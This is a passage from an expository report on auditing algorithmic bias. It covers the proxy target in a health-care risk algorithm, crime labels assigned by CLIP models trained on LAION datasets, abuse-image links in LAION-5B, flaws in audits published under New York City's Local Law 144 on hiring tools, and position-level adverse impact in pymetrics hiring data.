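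The 46.5 percent figure comes from the simulated swap, which used illnesses that patients turned out to have and that no algorithm could have known in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly describes it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the hospital's own data and changed only what they predicted, the difference was still large. The top 3 percent of patients was 14.1 percent Black if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black if it predicted chronic conditions.

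Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Cost was an understandable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more broadly that an audit often begins after someone has chosen the objective, so auditors can approve a system that is "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the stand-in represents the real goal. A dataset audit can include those questions, but the answers depend on the deployer's purpose, which is not in the data.

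### Effects that appear only after training

The caption audit in the previous section found slightly more hateful text per caption in LAION-2B than in the smaller LAION-400M. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 CLIP-type models trained on one dataset or the other. It found that the choice of dataset had much larger effects than this small difference would suggest, and that the effects went in different directions.

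The 14 models were saved versions of five designs, and only three of them had versions trained on both dataset sizes. Each model received 597 studio portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. Everyone had a neutral expression and wore an identical grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model chose the best match among eight captions. One described a human being, four described animals, and the others described a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person. The models almost never chose the animal captions. The table shows the percentage of portraits each design matched with "criminal". ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three designs, with about 428 million parameters, and the other two have about 150 million each.

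| | ViT-L-14, 400M | ViT-L-14, 2B | ViT-B-16, 400M | ViT-B-16, 2B | ViT-B-32, 400M | ViT-B-32, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12 | 77 | 89 | 49 | 99 | 80 |
| Latino men | 2 | 71 | 84 | 38 | 98 | 51 |
| White men | 8 | 61 | 63 | 27 | 89 | 33 |
| Asian men | 0 | 29 | 42 | 10 | 89 | 10 |
| Black women | 21 | 41 | 44 | 33 | 81 | 8 |
| White women | 2 | 23 | 13 | 21 | 9 | 1 |

With more data, the large model labelled far more people as criminals. The paper's abstract gives the increases as "65%" for Black men and "69%" for Latino men, but these are percentage points. The two smaller models used the label less often for almost every group. But in one of them, ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 points because the rate for white men fell much further. Whether the larger dataset made that model fairer depends on whether one measures how often it labels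 people as criminals or how much that rate differs between groups.

For Black men, the large model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. Its use of "suspicious person" fell by about 65 points, while "human being" rose by only about 1 point. For white women, its use of "human being" fell by 56 points. An earlier paper from the same group, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), concentrated on ViT-L-14, so it did not highlight the opposite trend in the smaller models.

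Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, caption wording or models could reverse the results. They also could not control how the developers had trained the models, including the number of passes through the data.

Later work confirms part of the finding. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested ViT-L-14 and ViT-B-32 on about 11,000 face portraits and on a second collection that showed people in scenes such as offices. They measured skew, the relative gap between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12 percent of one group and 8 percent of another as criminal, the skew is 0.04 ÷ 0.08 = 0.5. For ViT-L-14, the larger model, average racial skew in crime labels was higher with the larger training dataset, rising from 2.76 to 4.02 on the portraits and from 2.18 to 4.64 on the second collection. But the overall share of pictures given a crime label stayed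 at 3 percent on the portraits and fell from 8 to 7 percent on the second collection. When rates are this low, skew is sensitive to small changes, since rates of 1 and 5 percent give a skew of 4.

Two broader comparisons, which used other measures of bias, did not find that larger datasets made models worse. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) studied 131 CLIP models, testing, for example, whether a model placed European Americans closer than African Americans to pleasant words and pictures. The choice of dataset predicted bias best, and dataset size had no significant effect. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs and types of car in front of misleading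 backgrounds, and measured each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. Larger datasets were associated with higher accuracy on that group.

The two comparisons also give opposite impressions of DFN, a family of datasets for which a neural network selects the image-caption pairs. In Ghate and colleagues' tests, DFN had the strongest association with bias of any dataset family. In Sarridis and colleagues' tests, models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average worst-group accuracy on hair colour and the second highest on cars. Both results can be right, because associating a group with unpleasant words is a different failure from getting a blond man's hair colour wrong. An auditor who had only the DFN data would have struggled to predict either result.

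The evidence supports the claim that more LAION data increased racial inequality in the large model's crime labels, but it does not establish that larger datasets generally make models more biased.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION released the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

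Thiel used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely links, then checked them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

LAION had tried to prevent this by filtering out images suspected of being illegal, as Ghate and colleagues note. But the filter relied on a model's prediction of what a picture showed, not on a match with known illegal images. Most outside auditors could not have done this matching either, because child-protection organisations restrict access to the digital fingerprints it requires, and viewing or keeping the images is a crime in many countries. Audits of captions could not establish what the pictures showed.

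Random sampling would probably have failed too. The dataset had about 5.85 billion entries, so the 1,008 confirmed links were about one in 5.8 million. An auditor who drew a million entries at random would have had about a 16 percent chance of including any of them. The true number of illegal images was probably higher, since PhotoDNA detects only images already reported.

LAION withdrew the dataset when the report appeared and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Many of the links were probably already dead. LAION also offered a stricter version without most of the legal pornography. Removing so few links from more than 5 billion barely changes how the dataset represents women or Black people, and it does not change models already trained on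 it.

Other checks on large datasets have also come late. Girrbach and colleagues published their labels for the people in LAION-400M four years after the dataset's release.

### Undisclosed data and unfamiliar people

Researchers could at least examine LAION's datasets, because LAION publishes them. Many providers disclose much less. OpenAI did not release the 400 million image-caption pairs behind the original CLIP, and it did not disclose how it built GPT-4's training dataset in its 2023 technical report on the model. Google has not released WebLI, a collection of 10 billion image-caption pairs. Only six models ranked in the top 20 on both of Sarridis and colleagues' bias tests, and four of those were trained on WebLI. Outsiders can therefore test these models but cannot examine the data that may explain the results.

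Al Sahili and colleagues faced the same limit when they compared OpenAI's large CLIP model with a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M. On the face portraits, gender skew in crime labels was 0.23 for OpenAI's model and 2.18 for the LAION model, while racial skew was 5.28 for OpenAI's model and 2.76 for the LAION model. The datasets are a likely cause, but outsiders cannot search OpenAI's data for the captions or pictures responsible.

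Even a fully disclosed dataset does not show who the system will be used on. Suppose that 90 percent of the qualified applicants in the hiring tool's training data live in cities and 10 percent in rural areas. The tool wrongly rejects 5 percent of the qualified city applicants and 20 percent of the rural ones, so its overall error rate for qualified applicants is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 percent. The same tool, trained on the same data, would have an error rate of 12.5 percent at an employer whose qualified applicants are half rural. An employer's mix of applicants can also change after it starts using the tool.

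People the data barely cover may fare even worse. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) tested multilingual CLIP-type models and found the strongest race and gender skew in Hindi and Xhosa, the languages with the fewest captions. Spanish and French also amplified stereotypes despite having far more captions, so scarcity is not the only explanation. The paper attributes the effect in those two languages to their grammatical gender.

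### What a dataset audit can still locate

Defenders of dataset audits can reply that testing a system's output only detects a problem, while the data can show where it comes from. The health-care case supports them. Comparing scores with illness exposed the disparity, but it took a comparison of costs with illness to explain it. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a new target that combined health with cost. With the patients, inputs and training process unchanged, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the original target caused most of the bias.

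The same applies to illegal images. Testing an image generator might suggest that its training data contained abuse material, but someone still has to search the dataset to find and remove the links.

The evidence linking a model's behavior to its training data is weaker for skewed associations. Girrbach and colleagues could predict fairly well which words a model would associate with men or women, but their results for race were inconclusive. When models were trained on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, one design applied the "criminal" label more often and two others applied it less often for most groups, so a full explanation has to include the model as well as the data. Sarridis and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data by comparing models that differed only in their training dataset. Larger and more carefully selected datasets tended to do better, but this comparison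 cannot identify which images or captions made the difference.

To find that out, someone has to change the suspected part of the data, retrain the model and test it again. The provider of the hiring tool could do this with little computing power, because the dataset has only 200,000 applications. An outside auditor of a large commercial model usually has neither the data nor the computing power.

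## Bias audits of past decisions: New York City's hiring law

A bias audit of past decisions needs only a list of applicants with their group labels and results, not the training data or the computing power to retrain a model. In 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The City Council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

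### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that screens job applicants, or employees up for promotion, by giving them a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers such software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under a rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

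The employer in the warehouse example rejects everyone who scores below 0.65, so it relies on the score alone and the law applies. The law would apply even if managers interviewed everyone who passed and made the final choice themselves, because it also covers early screening.

If the employer combined the score with experience and references, weighting the score at 40 percent and the others at 30 percent each, the law would still cover the tool. If the score and experience counted for 35 percent each, the law would not cover it, even with the same software and scores, because the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion.

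The rule also leaves out software if people set all of its inputs and weights by hand. It defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so it does not cover tools that search for promising people who have not applied.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

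### Tools that select and tools that score

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, as in the earlier example of 50 men and 40 women. The groups are the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, so a complete audit has 23 impact ratios.

For a tool that scores people, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample and then calculates

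scoring rate = group members who score above the median ÷ all group members with a score

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate (the share of its members who score above the median) divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. Using the median gives a single figure for a tool that employers may use with different cut-offs, but it can miss a large gap at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92, for the women. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

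In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the audits published under the law, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the median for this reason. They want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they justify the exclusion and still report the category's size and rate. They must also state how many people assessed by the tool were left out of the calculations because their sex or race is unknown.

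The data should normally come from real use of the tool. An auditor may pool the records of several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own records. The rule permits "test data", meaning any data not from real use, when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then explain why test data were used and how they were produced.

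### A published summary but no pass mark

Before using the tool, the employer must post or link to a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. For each category, it also gives the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool.

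Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching the law.

Local Law 144 works mainly through disclosure. Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool the law covers, with instructions for requesting another selection process, but the rule does not require employers to provide one. Applicants keep whatever right they had to sue for discrimination, and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces a separate anti-discrimination law.

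The law's penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. One published estimate of the theoretical maximum is $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days.

### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. DCWP kept no public list, so the six researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and job position as one audit. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had published one. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web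 address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. The researchers had to leave out one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

Three quarters of the reports used real data and 16 percent used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9 percent used. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that returns random numbers. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with a large enough sample every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. A third, also based purely on test data, came with a dashboard that could mark results green, yellow or red and marked them all green.

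Among the audits that used real data, those posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues call such repeats "silent duplicates" because the reports do not mention them. All the duplicates they found were in audits by DCI Consulting Group. They could not establish the cause, and identical figures are not necessarily a mistake, since the rule allows audits to pool data from several employers. But readers often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer.

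Some reports also repeated their own figures. One gave results for several cut-offs, and the numbers for certain groups were the same at every cut-off.

The researchers also could not find the date of the tool's first use for 86 percent of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. For 62 percent, they could not identify the job, which the law does not require employers to disclose. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, in which case they needed no new audit. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

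### Impact ratios below 0.8

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each comparison separately, treating an audit's tables by race and by sex as two results. On that count, 23 percent of results included a ratio below 0.8. In 41 percent of those, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

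An earlier study of 13 audit reports found that 96 percent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This looks much more favorable, but the two results can be compatible because this one counts ratios and the other counts audits. If each of the 23 ratios in a complete audit had a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.96²³, or about 61 percent. This is only a rough check, since the same applicants appear in all three tables and the ratios are therefore not independent. An employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 even if its audit is among the 53 percent with at least one below.

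The audits also varied in their arithmetic. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained one that did, generally because the auditor had not used the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison. One auditor, for example, seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2 percent of the data, so a smaller group with a higher selection rate got a ratio above 1. In other audits, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

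DCWP's example of a selection audit contains an error. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. Its table by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections. The 13 extra applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 extra selections. With the second table's figures, the Hispanic impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

### When applicants' groups are unknown

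All these ratios leave out applicants whose race or sex the employer does not know. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants were missing this information, and in several they far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the result. Take a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose there are *x* applicants of unknown group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one. The true rate therefore lies between these limits:

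*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

Dividing both limits by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio. For simplicity, the calculation keeps that rate fixed.

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known women, 50 further applicants did not state their sex, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is on the four-fifths line. If all 50 were women and none were selected, the women's rate is at its lower limit of 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27, and the ratio is 0.53. If all 50 were women and all were selected, the rate is at its upper limit of 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6, and the ratio is 1.2, which would mean that women were the most selected group. The data are therefore compatible with either a large disadvantage or a clear advantage for women.

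The range narrows if the auditor knows, or assumes, more about the 50:

| What the auditor assumes about the 50 unknown applicants | Selection rate for women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as published audits do | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Any number of them may be women | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| Half are women, as among the known applicants | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.64 to 1.04 |
| Any number may be women, but the tool selected exactly 20 of the 50 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

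Some published audits stated how many applicants were missing a group label. In those audits, 70 percent of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8 if any number of the unlabeled applicants could belong to the group. The figure fell to 28 percent under the assumption that the unlabeled applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the labeled ones.

Small groups partly explain why the two figures are so far apart. For example, a tool might select 5 of the 10 known members of a group, in a pool of 500 applicants whose race is known and 50 whose race is not. If all 50 could belong to the group, its selection rate could be as low as 5 ÷ 60, or 8 percent. If the group makes up 2 percent of the unknown applicants, as it does of the known ones, only one of the 50 belongs to it, and its rate is at least 5 ÷ 11, or 45 percent.

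Neither percentage measures how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The 70 percent figure comes from assigning the same missing applicants to each group in turn, though they cannot all belong to every group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They preferred this calculation because it requires the fewest assumptions, and because they read earlier research as suggesting that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who state it. The 28 percent figure depends on that resemblance, though it still allows for the possibility that the tool selected all or none of the missing applicants.

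An auditor can do better by using the selection rate of the unknown applicants, which the tool already records and which requires no group labels. The last row of the table uses this rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require auditors to report it, but Local Law 144 requires only the number of unknown applicants.

Some companies drew much stronger conclusions than such data allow. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked group labels for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

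### Null compliance

Unlike the evidence so far, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) includes employers that had published nothing. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The figures do not show that 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law, because only some of the possible explanations involve a violation. Some employers may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing the result was too risky. Still others may have posted the report where the students did not find it and sent their notices by email.

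Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they do not know how many employers the law covers. Whether the law covers an employer depends on how much weight the employer gives the model's score in its internal process. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different legal duties, and applicants have no way to check which duties apply.

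Wright and colleagues point out that regulators commonly let companies decide first whether a rule applies to them. But a law based on transparency depends on the public noticing when disclosures are missing. Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results, because an impact ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the fines under Local Law 144.

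If employers with poor figures are more likely to withhold them, the published audits will make the tools in use look fairer overall than they are. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8, but nobody can test this without the unpublished audits.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. This would have saved the researchers most of their searching and prevented employers from quietly replacing old results. These steps alone would not reveal an employer that wrongly considers its tool exempt. The enforcing agency would have to look inside the hiring process to find that out.

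### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these cases concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and produced the repeated results described above.

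The 17 potential problems are not proven violations, and several may involve the same company. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed potential problems in documents available to it, but it shows nothing about employers that published no audit.

DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

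DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about automated hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. On one of those calls, the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article, DCWP received only two complaints about such tools during the period under review.

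DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But receiving only two complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most callers cannot get through, and applicants seldom know that a tool has scored their applications.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, help from the technology office, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The first two refusals matter most for null compliance, because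 an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt is unlikely to attract a complaint.

Accounts differ on whether DCWP could have searched for violations earlier. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt's summary, the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed such investigations and that DCWP had rarely conducted them.

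### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, DCWP's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the requirements in force since July 2023, with no pass mark and the same definition of a covered tool. The planned withdrawal of the 1978 federal guidelines would not change the formula, because DCWP wrote it into its own rule.

Sam Levine, who previously directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of DCWP, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's budget and staff. It also gained a Research and Analytics Division. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that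 emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to the newspaper The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff who can analyse data could improve the reviews that the Comptroller criticised. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. Hoodline reports that the office would run an online complaint portal, publish advice for consumers and recommend enforcement actions, but could not impose penalties itself. The office would make complaining easier, though applicants would still have to suspect that something was wrong.

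The New York City Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not amend Local Law 144 or place duties on private employers.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions. Local Law 144 has no such prohibition, so an employer in New York City can comply with it even if the impact ratio it publishes is very low.

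## How pooled figures, small groups and guessed group labels mislead

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool for two jobs, and 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each.

| | Group X | Group Y | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 90 of 100 advance | 60 of 100 advance | 0.67 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 advance | 70 of 100 advance | 0.57 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 advance | 130 of 200 advance | 1.00 |

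An audit that pools the two jobs finds a selection rate of 65 percent for both groups and an impact ratio of 1. Yet the selection rates for each job breach the four-fifths rule, to the disadvantage of group Y in job A and group X in job B. The pooled figures hide these gaps because they cancel out.

Pooling figures from two jobs can produce a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose 80 percent of applicants from every group advance in job A and 20 percent advance in job B. If 80 of 100 people from group X apply for job A and the other 20 for job B, while 100 people from group Y do the reverse, 68 people from group X advance and only 32 from group Y. The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, although the two groups advance at the same rate within each job. This is a form of Simpson's paradox.

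### Four million applications to one vendor

Outsiders rarely get the records needed to look for such gaps in real hiring, especially where auditors may pool several employers' data, as in New York. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained such records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

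To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 employees who already did that job play games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. It then trained the model to tell those employees apart from random players in its database. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, and the model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8 percent of applications received no recommendation. The researchers treated these as rejections because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for people to read. They did not see whom the employers hired.

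The access agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a publication and demand the removal of confidential company information, but the company could not veto the findings. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the university would then have to stop using the data. Access ran until 31 December 2025, and the university had to delete the data when access ended. It could not share the records without the company's consent, so other researchers cannot recheck the results unless pymetrics supplies the data again.

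### Pooled rates and rates for each position

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest, well above four fifths.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the 1978 federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

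| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Group members who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

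The 10.62 percent of positions flagged is a share of the 772 tested, not of all 1,746. The flagged positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications because many of them had large applicant pools. Gaps are also easier to detect in larger pools, so the tests were more likely to flag popular positions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, reports that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants applied for jobs with adverse impact. In the paper, these are percentages of applications. The percentages of applicants are higher, about 31 and 19, because someone who applies for several jobs is counted if even one of them has adverse impact. For example, if ten people each apply for two jobs, and five of them each send one application to a job with adverse impact, that is 25 percent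 of the applications but 50 percent of the people.

The summary also says the system "discriminated" in these positions, which is a stronger claim than the paper's finding of adverse impact. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove a violation. The researchers could not measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

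Pooling by occupation hid most of the gaps too. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. The researchers recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately, and note that New York's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level results.

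### Small samples and many tests

Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison, so chance has more influence on the result. To decide whether a gap is statistically significant, the study used a standard z-test:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s*₂ is that of the group of interest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. If two groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 5 percent of the time.

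Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.78, but z is 0.11 ÷ 0.070, or about 1.6, so this would not count as adverse impact under the study's test. With the same rates and 160 people in each group, z would be 1.98 and it would count.

A significance test can miss a serious disadvantage in a small group. If a tool advances 150 of 300 white applicants and 5 of 15 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67, but z is only 1.3, which is not statistically significant. Fifteen people are too few to tell whether the tool treats Black applicants much worse or a few of them were unlucky. Without the test, though, the impact ratio can suggest a disadvantage where there is none. Two groups of 30 people, each person with a 50 percent chance of advancing, would produce an impact ratio below 0.8 more than a third of the time.

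Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Even if every position were fair, each would have about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant gap to the disadvantage of Black applicants, so about 19 of the 772 positions would show one. This figure is rough because the study compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, which makes false alarms more likely, but required a ratio below 0.8, which makes them less likely. An auditor who tests one tool repeatedly has a similar problem.

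The study used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which works with p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with

0.05 × *i* ÷ number of tests

The auditor finds the largest p-value that is no larger than its limit, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Four of the p-values are below the usual 0.05, but only the three smallest remain significant after the correction.

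The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6 percent) to 82 (10.6 percent). The number fell from 75 to 47 for Asian applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent, which would be about 4 of the 82.

The 54 positions that dropped out for Black applicants after correction may still be unfair. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to law enforcement, since a regulator may investigate a single employer rather than search through hundreds. But a regulator who chose that employer because its figures looked bad would still need to allow for the number of employers searched. A significant z-test result is evidence that the two rates differ, but the true impact ratio may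 still be above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

### Two earlier checks of pymetrics

Researchers at pymetrics analysed 60 of its models, which 26 employers used to screen about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones, and concluded that building models to avoid adverse impact is effective.

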